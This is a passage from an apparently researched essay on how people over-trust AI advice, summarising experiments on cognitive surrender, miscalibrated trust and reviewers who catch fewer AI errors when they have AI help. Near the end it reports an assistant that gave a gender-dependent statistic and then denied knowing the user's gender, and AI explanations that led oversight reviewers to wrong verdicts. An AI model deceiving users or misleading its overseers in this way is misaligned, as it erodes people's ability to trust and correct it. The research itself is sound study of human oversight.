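Under this payment rule, participants should answer whenever they are more than 50 percent sure. In the second experiment, paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 74, so answering was a sensible decision given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. The analyst made the same mistake when she skipped the lawyer's review.

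Whether participants declined to answer may be an imperfect measure of their judgement, for two reasons. In the unpaid groups, a wrong answer was penalised no more than "I don't know", so someone might type the AI's answer without much believing it. The researchers also counted blank responses and random typing as declining. A bored participant without AI might leave the box empty, while an equally bored one with AI could copy what was on the screen, and this would look like a loss of judgement when it was only a lack of effort. Boredom may well explain some of the effect, but the confidence ratings and the wide gap that remained when people were paid make it unlikely to explain most of it.

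It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI, because none of the experiments gave people the same wrong answers from another source, such as a stranger or a web page. Marcoccia and colleagues point to a contrast with older research, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. But those studies mostly dealt with matters on which people had already formed an opinion, and few people would already have one on a question like the one about Monica's car. Any plausible answer might have had the same effect, whatever its source. The researchers leave open whether people stopped declining to answer because they trusted the AI, because having an answer available made it feel easier to commit, or because fluent text weakened their sense of not knowing.

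### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Film details are hard to check without watching the film, but a second set of experiments used problems that people could check in a few seconds. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people immediately think it costs ten, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

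Some participants worked alone, and others could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, those working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was set to give the right answer, and 31.5 percent when it was set to give the wrong one. They were also more confident than those working alone, at 77 compared with 65 on a 100-point scale. Those who happened to get more wrong advice were not measurably less confident.

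Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it overrides one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish it from ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of one's own reasoning.

Press reports have given different figures for how often people followed the wrong advice. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8 percent of the time. Across all three experiments, such people followed the wrong answer 73.2 percent of the time, rejected it and found the right answer 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but made a different mistake 7.1 percent of the time. These percentages leave out people who never opened the chat, as Shaw stressed to Dolan (2026) in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*. In the first experiment, people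 opened the chat on only about half the puzzles, so they followed wrong advice on about 42 percent of the puzzles where it was available.

Even 79.8 percent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. When people worked alone, more than half of their answers were wrong. A better measure is the drop in accuracy caused by wrong advice. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points across all the puzzles, or by about 27 points on the puzzles where people opened the chat, if an unopened chat made no difference. So of the roughly 80 in 100 who ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer, perhaps a third would have got the puzzle right without it.

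The term "surrender" also implies that people accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, but the researchers did not observe whether they checked. Shaw and Nave classed an answer as surrender if it matched the chatbot's wrong one. Some people who gave these answers may have read the explanation carefully, found it convincing, and missed the error.

Their second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Time pressure cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent on a puzzle without AI. It also cut accuracy among people who used the chatbot regularly, from 80.0 to 71.3 percent with right advice and from 20.4 to 12.1 percent with wrong advice. People followed wrong advice about as often with the timer as without it. Even under time pressure, regular users who got right advice were far more accurate than participants who had neither AI nor a time limit.

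In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20 percent in the group without payment or feedback. Their accuracy rose from 30.7 to 45.5 percent when the advice was wrong and from 68.5 to 81.0 percent when it was right. Because the rewards and feedback came together, the experiment can't show which helped.

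Accuracy without AI rose even more, from 42.4 to 64.2 percent. With wrong advice, the rewarded participants therefore scored 19 points lower than they did alone, compared with 12 points lower for the others. Each person did only one puzzle without AI, so these estimates are rough. They suggest that rewards and feedback made people better at puzzles in general but did little to reduce the harm from wrong advice.

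Shaw and Nave's results are more favourable to AI than the word "surrender" implies. The chatbot in the first experiment was wrong about half the time, which would make it a terrible product, yet people with access to it averaged about 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for those working alone. Let a be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot gives the right answer. If people behaved the same way whatever a was, access would raise average accuracy whenever

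71.0 × a + 31.5 × (1 − a) > 45.8,

which holds for any a above about 0.36. For the rewarded participants in the third experiment, who did better alone, the same calculation gives about 0.53. Ordinary AI systems clear both thresholds easily on puzzles like these. A policy of following the advice can be a good one and still leave people unable to notice the cases in which it fails.

### Confidence when the advice is mostly good

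Both sets of experiments used far more wrong answers than most people encounter. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) came closer to normal use by asking people to plan events, such as a camping trip or an office retreat. The advice came from GPT-4 and was sensible but incomplete, because the researchers had removed one important step from each plan.

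In their second experiment, they randomly assigned 300 people to receive the advice or not. Those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. Because the assignment was random, the advice must have caused the increase. People who chose to get advice or relied on it heavily wrote more detailed plans, probably because the AI's text was long, but they often failed to notice that the key step was missing. It is understandable that they felt better about a longer plan, since much of it may have been better. No sentence in the AI's plan was false, so a reader checking it line by line would have found nothing to correct. An AI that misses the exception in the analyst's contract makes the same kind of error.

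The gain in self-confidence fits older findings about search engines. Marcoccia and colleagues cite 2015 research in which searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things, apparently because they mistook information they could look up for their own knowledge. A search may at least turn up pages that contradict each other, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer.

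In a commentary on another study, WBUR (2026), a Boston public radio station, reported that almost everyone who used AI overestimated how well they had done, whatever their skill level. Normally, weaker performers overrate themselves the most. If AI removes that difference, being good at a task protects people less from misjudging their own work.

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

When advice is usually right, it is hard to tell whether people who defer to it are being sensible or failing to use their judgement. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore chose questions that the AI would get wrong. They argue that deference to the AI in their experiments cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because its advice was nearly always wrong.

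This goes too far, because participants did not know that the tool was unreliable. They had to rely on their existing beliefs about AI systems, and those beliefs presumably came from better systems. The researchers also put the six questions to leading models in July 2026. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each gave acceptable answers to five of the six, according to the paper's own key. An average confidence of 76 would have been slightly too low for either of those systems. The experiments show a great deal of what Fok and Weld call outcome-graded over-reliance, but they do not establish whether participants were following a bad strategy.

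The objection is weaker for Shaw and Nave's rewarded participants. They learned after every puzzle whether they had been right, so they could have worked out that the chatbot was often wrong, but they still followed 58 percent of its wrong answers. They could also have checked any answer with a few seconds of arithmetic, so the difficulty of checking can't explain why they didn't. People therefore seem to accept fluent answers out of habit even when they can check them, and the habit is probably no weaker when checking is harder.

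Neither set of experiments can show how often AI misleads people in daily life, which depends on both how often the AI is wrong and how often people follow its wrong answers. If 5 percent of answers are wrong and people follow 73 percent of those, they adopt the AI's error on fewer than 4 questions in 100. At the illustrative 15 percent error rate for the analyst's hard clauses, it would be about 11 in 100. But the 73 percent was measured on puzzles and may not apply to contracts. People might be more careful when their own money or job is at stake, or less careful with a system that rarely fails. Marcoccia and colleagues say that no one has yet tested whether AI advice reduces "I don't know" answers as much when the AI is usually right.

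The design of experiments may also encourage people to rely on AI too much. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* that a long series of similar decisions could make participants more complacent than they would be in many real situations. The experiments here had six film questions or seven puzzles, so this is less of a worry than in experiments with dozens of decisions. Low pay is a bigger worry, because the base payment in the film experiments was 30 pence, which is too little to persuade most people to watch a film.

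Much weaker evidence from ordinary use points the same way. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students in focus groups described how they had stopped evaluating the information and code that AI gave them, and had then come to rely on it more. One said that they did not trust it completely, "but it has better knowledge than me". Several were ashamed of this, and some were angry at an AI that was so confident when it was wrong. A few students' recollections cannot show how common this experience is, but they do show that a person can doubt an AI in general and still defer to a particular answer. Most of the experiments above did not test persuasion over repeated conversations, since they gave people a single answer to each question.

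For the analyst, failing to recognise that she doesn't understand the hard clause could do more harm than skipping a check, because she will send it to the lawyer only if she realises she doesn't understand it. She knew this before she asked the AI, but after reading four clear paragraphs about the clause she may feel that she understands it, even though she is no better able to say whether the exception applies. None of these experiments offered participants an expert to ask, so we can't tell from them how often people in her position stop asking one.

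## Why experience often fails to correct the trust

Long use of an AI system often fails to correct excessive trust in it, because users learn how reliable the system is only when they find out whether its answers were right. With problems they cannot check themselves, they seldom find out. After a year of contract questions, the analyst may still not know how well her system reads contracts.

### What a user who rarely checks gets to see

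A user discovers an error either by checking the answer or by noticing trouble caused by acting on it. Suppose the analyst asks 200 questions in a year, and 20 of the answers are wrong. She checks one answer in ten, picked at random, and spots the mistake in half of the wrong answers she checks. Of the 20 answers she checks, about two will be wrong, and she will spot about one of them.

If she remembers the year as 200 answers and one mistake, the AI seems to fail 0.5 percent of the time. The true rate is 10 percent. If she counts only the answers she checked, she gets one in 20, or 5 percent, which is still only half the true rate, because a check that misses an error looks to her like a check on a right answer. In the notation of the rule for when checking pays, with s for the share of answers she checks, she sees mistakes in

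(1 − p) × s × d = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005

of all answers. To work back to the true rate she would need to know d, the share of errors that her checks catch, and she can't learn that from her own checks.

People with this AI and these habits would discover an average of one error over the year, but more than a third of them would discover none. Each of the 20 wrong answers has a 5 percent chance of being discovered, so the chance that all 20 stay hidden is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent.

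*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes a simple formula for how experience changes such an estimate. People average their starting belief with the share of answers that proved right, giving the starting belief the weight of some number of answers. Suppose the analyst starts at 90 percent and gives that belief the weight of ten answers. If she learned the truth about all 200 answers, 180 of which were right, her estimate would stay at (9 + 180) / 210, or 90 percent. If she instead counts the 199 that caused no trouble as right, it rises to (9 + 199) / 210, or 99 percent.

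Trattner's theory, which simulations and earlier research support so far, also assumes that people check an AI less as it seems more reliable. The analyst at 99 percent would then check fewer than one answer in ten and see even fewer mistakes. Older research on automation supports this assumption. Trattner cites a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that after about 20 minutes, operators who also had other tasks were much worse at noticing failures if the automation's reliability had been constant than if it had varied.

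Some errors do become apparent without a check. The supplier's invoice will show the analyst the actual payment, but not until next quarter, and by then a change in the quantity ordered may also have changed the payment. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that feedback on financial or dietary advice often comes late. A failed job application can have many causes besides bad advice, and some historical and personal questions are never settled.

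People who check AI advice only when something seems wrong will miss errors that cause no obvious problem. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of novices who made charts with ChatGPT, found only three attempts to verify the data. Participants tended to react only after something seemed to have gone wrong. Several trusted charts because they looked clear, without recognising the charts' design flaws.

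Even sensible checking can mislead. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, the analyst should check the easy clauses herself but not the hard ones. She then sees mistakes in about 4 percent of the easy clauses, close to the true 5 percent, but learns nothing about the hard ones, which the AI misreads 15 percent of the time.

### Assistants that were always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can learn how reliable an AI is without being told the right answers. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer,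 and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. The last question was one they had been very unsure about. Of those whose assistant had been right every time, 95 percent switched to its answer, compared with 80 percent if it had been right half the time and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. Most students in this last group followed an assistant that they had just seen fail four times in a row, even though they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7 on average. The researchers estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance, so the students may have felt that they had nothing better to go on.

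The second experiment was the same except that its 128 students got no feedback. They switched 90, 88 and 89 percent of the time, so four wrong answers in a row did not noticeably reduce how often they switched.

Because the first two experiments took place at different times, the third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not. It also made participants harder to persuade. The last question was now the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, participants followed a previously helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and a previously unhelpful one 21 percent. Without feedback, they followed the helpful one 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, a difference that could easily be chance.

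The table shows the percentage who adopted the adviser's answer in the last conversation, by how often the adviser had been right in the first four.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, AI | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| Second, AI | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| Third, AI | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
| Third, AI | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| Fourth, AI | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
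| Fourth, human | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

In the last conversation of the third experiment, 67 percent of the people who knew that the assistant had been right four times out of four switched from a correct answer that they were almost sure of to a wrong one. Without feedback, only 38 percent switched, although the assistant was equally good. The researchers had not planned to test this comparison, but it suggests that feedback can increase over-reliance as well as reduce it.

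Some participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line message with the assistant's answer, instead of having a conversation. These messages persuaded 17 percent of people, compared with 42 percent for conversations, but they were still more persuasive when the assistant had a good record and participants received feedback. People may simply learn whether a source tends to be right, without building any special trust through conversation.

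In the first four conversations of the second experiment, participants without feedback adopted the assistant's answer in 83 percent of disagreements if it was always right and 53 percent if it was always wrong. Although they rejected almost half of the false claims, they followed both assistants equally in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

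The design of the experiments also made that conclusion harder to reach. For the first four conversations, the researchers chose two questions that the participant had confidently got right and two that they had confidently got wrong. An assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong each agreed with the participant on two of the four, so participants could not judge an assistant's accuracy by how often it agreed with them. Outside the laboratory, someone who knows a subject well can learn from disagreements, because they will disagree more often with a bad adviser than with a good one. But the analyst does not know contract law, so when she disagrees with the AI, she has little basis for telling which of them is wrong.

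In the fourth experiment, 263 adults took advice from either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and all of them got feedback. Over the five conversations, they ended up with the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human's 65 percent. In the first conversation, 83 percent adopted the AI's answer when it disagreed with theirs, and 50 percent adopted the human's. The AI was much more persuasive with a perfect record than with a mixed one, but the record made little difference to how persuasive the human advisers were.

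The human advisers in this comparison were other members of the public, not experts. The researchers had told them which answer to argue for, whether or not they believed it. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they argued for the right answer, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI systems and lose it when they learn of mistakes. If so, people who get no feedback can over-rely on these systems just by keeping the trust they started with.

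The experiments differ from ordinary use in several ways. Participants earned nothing for right answers, and five short conversations in one sitting are a poor substitute for months of use. The researchers also told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts, so its wrong answers may have been more convincing than ordinary errors. The AI was wrong every time, which makes it far worse than any real product but should also have made its unreliability easier to notice.

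### Physicians and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with relevant training notice an AI's failures without feedback. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what the participants believed was an AI system with 96 percent accuracy. The researchers had set the advice by hand so that it was right for nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

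| Block of ten sounds | Accuracy of the AI's advice | Accuracy of the physicians with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 81% |
| Second | 60% | Above the AI's, below unaided physicians' |
| Third | 50% | Above the AI's, below unaided physicians' |
| Fourth | 0% | 58% |

In the first block, the physicians would have done better to accept all of the AI's advice. In the fourth, they followed 42 percent of its wrong advice. They would have made some of those mistakes without the AI, but in the last three blocks they did worse with its advice than physicians did unaided.

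Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5 percent) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5 percent) said they had noticed a decline.

Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected this form of cognitive forcing to help, but this group did worse in the last block, with 52 percent correct compared with 65 percent in the group that saw the advice first. Only a third of those who answered first reported a decline, even when asked.

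That is surprising, because people who write down their own answer first can see how often the AI disagrees with them. Suppose a physician is right 80 percent of the time alone, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with an AI that is right 90 percent of the time on about 26 sounds in 100, and with an AI that is always wrong on about 80. In a block of ten sounds, disagreements would rise from two or three to about eight.

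Many of the physicians may have taken the disagreements as evidence of their own mistakes. In the group that answered before seeing the advice, confidence in the unaided answers fell over the four blocks, although their accuracy did not. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the advice fell from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and trust in the system fell by about the same amount. Confidence appeared to fall sooner than trust, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggested that physicians questioned their own judgement before they questioned the AI. A physician who believes that a system is 96 percent accurate has some reason to doubt their own answer first.

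The experiment has several limits. Eighteen of the participants were still students, and only 17 percent had used digital recordings of heart sounds before. Every participant went through the blocks in the same order, so other changes over the session could have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. It is therefore unclear how much the bad advice and the mismatch each contributed to the drop in accuracy. Participants knew almost nothing about the patients, whereas a physician on a ward would have other symptoms to go by but would also be busier. A real malfunction might also be subtler than a fall from 90 percent to zero within 40 cases.

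### Trust carried over from other tasks

When the analyst doesn't see one of the AI's errors, her estimate of its accuracy stays too high. She can also apply an accurate estimate to a kind of question it doesn't cover, as she did with the AI's record on easy clauses.

The best evidence for this comes from *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In the study, 240 participants worked with one simulated AI system on three tasks, in random order. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 30 percent for finding grammar errors, 60 percent for planning a day's travel and 90 percent for answering questions about pictures. For each of ten items per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the right answer and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right.

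People's estimates of the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. Those whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about three points higher, or four in a simpler analysis. Some of this could reflect general optimism about AI, although the main analysis partly adjusted for differences between people. The AI's actual accuracy in one task, which depended on the random order, also predicted what people expected in the next, which is better evidence that experience itself carried over.

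Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as a departure from rational belief. That seems too strict, because the same system did all three tasks, and its performance on one is some evidence about its performance on the others. But how much trust should carry over depends on how strongly the system's abilities on different tasks are correlated, which few users know.

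Raising a user's trust by a few points can be enough to change a decision. Suppose a year of excellent grammar corrections raises the analyst's opinion of the AI by 25 points, and three-tenths of that increase carries over to contracts. If she would otherwise have correctly estimated its accuracy on hard clauses at 85 percent, she now estimates it at 92.5 percent. That is above the level, about 89 percent, at which the lawyer's review stops seeming worth its fee.

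This experiment shows people carrying trust between different kinds of task, which is not quite the same as carrying it from easy tasks to hard ones. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) comes closer to testing that, using maths problems whose difficulty was measured by how many people got them wrong. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder, though they expected a smaller drop than for a human. They also raised their estimates more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. So people do not fully carry trust from easy tasks to hard ones. In fact, they overestimated how much difficulty mattered, because the model, GPT-3.5, did about equally well on the problems people find easy and the ones they find hard.

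An AI's success on hard problems can also lead people to trust it too much on easy ones. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign each of 60 maths problems to either a human or an AI, and told them only whether the one they picked had solved it. The AI solved 66 percent of both the easy and the hard problems. Humans solved 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34 percent of participants ended up choosing it for every problem, compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented the same AI as a neutral "black box". Having seen the AI beat humans on hard problems, some participants apparently concluded that it must also beat them on easy ones. Once they stopped choosing humans for easy problems, they no longer saw how well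 humans did on them.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people guessing where a model would succeed after seeing what it got right or wrong elsewhere. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people in this study used a model's performance in maths to judge how it would do in physics, but not in literature. If people generalise mainly between subjects that seem related, the analyst is more likely to trust a model on hard clauses because it handled easy ones than to trust it on contracts because it did well on grammar. None of these experiments tested this on problems that participants could not check.

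### When people do learn

Quick feedback does change people's minds. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people who disagreed with the always-wrong assistant adopted its answer 56 percent of the time in the first conversation and 35 percent in the fourth. Participants in the three-task experiment also revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. For example, someone whose estimate should have fallen from 90 to 75 percent after ten answers would typically have lowered it to about 82 percent.

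*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small response to errors when money was at stake. The researchers showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If people had expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had just seen, and had cared only about the average payoff, bids would have fallen by 20 cents between the first group and the last, instead of six. Some may have thought they could write better instructions than the ones they had seen. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw failures on simple diagrams and those who saw failures on complex ones.

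Earlier research found much stronger reactions to algorithms' mistakes. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion. Anthis and colleagues summarise it as people abandoning fairly simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and judging them more harshly than they would a human adviser. Biswas and colleagues add that a few visible errors can put people off an algorithm even when it is better than the alternative. The newer experiments did not find such a sharp drop in trust, perhaps because people now expect AI systems to make some mistakes.

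Algorithm aversion is compatible with the evidence of high and persistent trust because it starts with an error that people can see. Suppose the analyst's AI gives a contract date in the wrong century. She might stop using it altogether, and in the earlier example she would then read 60 clauses in 100 correctly instead of 90. If the AI overlooks an exception in an appendix, she doesn't notice and trusts it as much as before. Her trust therefore depends more on how obvious the errors are than on how many there are.

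Dreyfuss and Raux found this kind of reaction in a field experiment with a parenting chatbot. They showed parents and expectant parents real answers that were equally useless, but some contained more understandable mistakes than others. For example, a question about which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, which is an understandable mistake, or advice on baby food, which is a strange one. The strange mistakes reduced trust by 75 percent more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39 percent of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. Yet the chatbot's answers were mostly very useful, and a strange mistake did not indicate that the chatbot made mistakes more often.

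People can also learn an AI's accuracy from someone who has measured it, without discovering its errors themselves. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked people to read transcripts of a 1950s television game show and work out which of three contestants was telling the truth. Participants made a guess, saw an AI's guess and could switch to it. When the AI was right only 20 percent of the time and participants didn't know this, they did worse after seeing its guesses than they had done alone. When they knew the figure, they relied on the AI less and no longer did worse. With an AI that was right 60 percent of the time, they improved whether or not they knew its accuracy. The researchers attributed the excess reliance on the weaker systems to people's high expectations of AI.

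Telling users how accurate a system is helps only while the figure remains true for the cases they are judging. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had also been told that the system was 96 percent accurate, which may have made it harder for them to believe that it was failing.

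## How AI help changes a reviewer's ability to catch errors

Many organisations deal with unreliable AI answers by having someone review them. Suppose the analyst's company, after one bad forecast, requires a contracts manager to approve every clause the AI interprets. The manager knows more about contracts than the analyst does and can change any answer. The review protects the company only if the manager notices when the AI is wrong. Several experiments suggest that people notice errors less often when they can see the AI's answer or have its help with the review.

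### Why overall accuracy can mislead

The obvious way to judge a reviewer is to count how many of their final answers are right. But that count mixes cases in which the AI was right, where the reviewer only has to leave the answer alone, with cases in which it was wrong, where the reviewer has to notice and fix it. Let a be the share of answers the AI gets right. Let q1 be the share of those on which the reviewer is also right, and q0 the catch rate, which is the same share for the answers the AI gets wrong. The reviewer's overall accuracy is then

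a × q1 + (1 − a) × q0.

Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question about each of 100 clauses and gets 90 right. A manager who approves every answer unread scores 90 percent but catches none of the errors. If the manager instead works through every clause and is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the AI is, the score falls to 80 percent. The manager then catches eight of the AI's ten errors but also overturns 18 of its 90 right answers.

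If the manager's word is final and all mistakes cost the same, the company really is better off with the manager who reads nothing. But it is then paying for a review that does no work, which the score of 90 percent does not reveal. What a review adds to the AI's own answers is the number of errors corrected minus the number of right answers spoiled. Per answer, that is

(1 − a) × q0 − a × (1 − q1).

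For 100 clauses it comes to zero for the first manager and minus ten for the second.

The company could also send a clause to the lawyer whenever the second manager and the AI disagree. The lawyer would then read 26 clauses instead of 100, and would see eight of the AI's ten errors. With the first manager, the lawyer would see none of the errors, because that manager never disagrees with the AI. A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if they make different mistakes, but AI help can take that usefulness away.

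### What happened to the catch rate with AI help

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured how AI help changes reviewers' ability to catch errors, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items in eight datasets. Many of the items resembled the work of overseeing AI systems, such as deciding whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. Three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the reviewers' answer.

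Some reviewers worked alone, and others had one of two kinds of AI help. In the first, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. In the second, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered the ones it was confident about, and left the rest to the reviewer.

Reviewers who had Sonnet's list caught 20.6 percent of Sonnet's errors, compared with 36.7 percent for reviewers working alone. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7 percent with the list and 62.5 percent without it.

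Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points because a gain on the items Sonnet got right nearly cancelled the loss on the items it got wrong. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3 percent of items. On those, unaided reviewers were right about 76 percent of the time, and reviewers with the list did 7.3 points better, which added 0.653 × 7.3 = 4.8 points to overall accuracy. On the other 34.7 percent of items, the catch rate fell by 16.1 points, which subtracted 0.347 × 16.1 = 5.6 points.

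The table converts the percentages into numbers of items per 100, with small differences from rounding.

| Per 100 items | Sonnet's errors, reviewers alone | Sonnet's errors, with its list | Gemini's errors, reviewers alone | Gemini's errors, with its smaller questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right on its own | 65.3 | 65.3 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
| AI errors that reviewers got right | 12.7 | 7.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
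| Right AI answers that reviewers got wrong | 15.5 | 10.7 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| Reviewers right overall | 62.5 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Catch rate | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Gemini's help raised overall accuracy by two points, and reviewers who had it did slightly better than Gemini alone. But they also missed about five more of Gemini's errors in every 100 items, which the overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

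Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided reviewers would be right on 78.0 percent of items. If the reviewers had seen Sonnet's list, that person would be right on only about 72.4 percent. Shi and colleagues also tried to make this choice automatically, using signals such as how confident the AI and the reviewers were. Across 260 combinations of dataset, signal and reviewers, even the best-performing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the more accurate of the two sources. An automatic rule is therefore unlikely to catch errors that reviewers stop catching.

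The researchers call these comparisons observational. They ran each condition as a separate study in the summer of 2026, and their records do not establish that they assigned people to conditions at random. They also classified the AI as right or wrong by the answer it gave on its own, which was not always the answer reviewers saw. On two datasets of factual questions, the AI could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped reviewers.

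This matters most for one of those datasets, on which accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's list. People working alone may have looked up the answers, while people with a list may have just picked from it. If so, the list led them to do less research, which is a different problem from trusting the AI too much, but nobody recorded who searched. Still, both kinds of help came with a large drop in the catch rate. The drop also appears when the researchers score reviewers individually and weight each dataset equally (12.6 points with Sonnet's help and 10.8 with Gemini's).

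### How the help misled reviewers

Shi and colleagues had designed Sonnet's list to discourage people from just following the AI. It included alternatives, came in random order and did not show which answer Sonnet ranked first. Yet when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time on items about deception, and 16 percent on items that asked which of two replies a user had preferred. Since they could not see the ranking, they probably went by the reasons Sonnet gave, which may have been more convincing for the answer it ranked first.

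In one conversation, an assistant gave a user a statistic that made sense only if the user was male, then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided reviewers judged the denial deceptive. Sonnet's list included the answer "not deceptive", with the reasoning that the assistant had truthfully said it did not know. Two of the three reviewers who had the list chose that answer.

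Gemini's smaller questions were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to people. But on items about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the answers and left no blanks in 86.5 percent of sessions. Reviewers mostly read through its answers instead of contributing their own.

Reviewers misled by AI help could still take a long time over their answers. On one item about which of two replies a user had preferred, Gemini's filled-in answers mostly favoured the wrong reply, and all three reviewers who saw them chose it, taking between 57 and 347 seconds. The three unaided reviewers all chose the right one, taking between 27 and 80 seconds. A company that measured diligence by time spent would have rated the misled reviewers more highly. The researchers picked examples like this because the help had changed people's answers so much, so they don't show how often it misleads. Across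 the datasets, though, large increases in time also did not reliably come with better accuracy.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

The contracts manager might do better with time to look things up. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom had that time. They judged 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, revised their estimates, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave final estimates. The researchers had told them that the AI was usually, but not always, right. It was right on 75 percent of the questions.

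After roughly 16 hours of research each, participants' accuracy was about 74 percent, which they could have matched by accepting every AI answer. Half of them also received six research questions, written by the same AI, to help them test its answer, but this group did no better, at 73 percent. For the items the AI got wrong, experts judged that only 39 percent of these questions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

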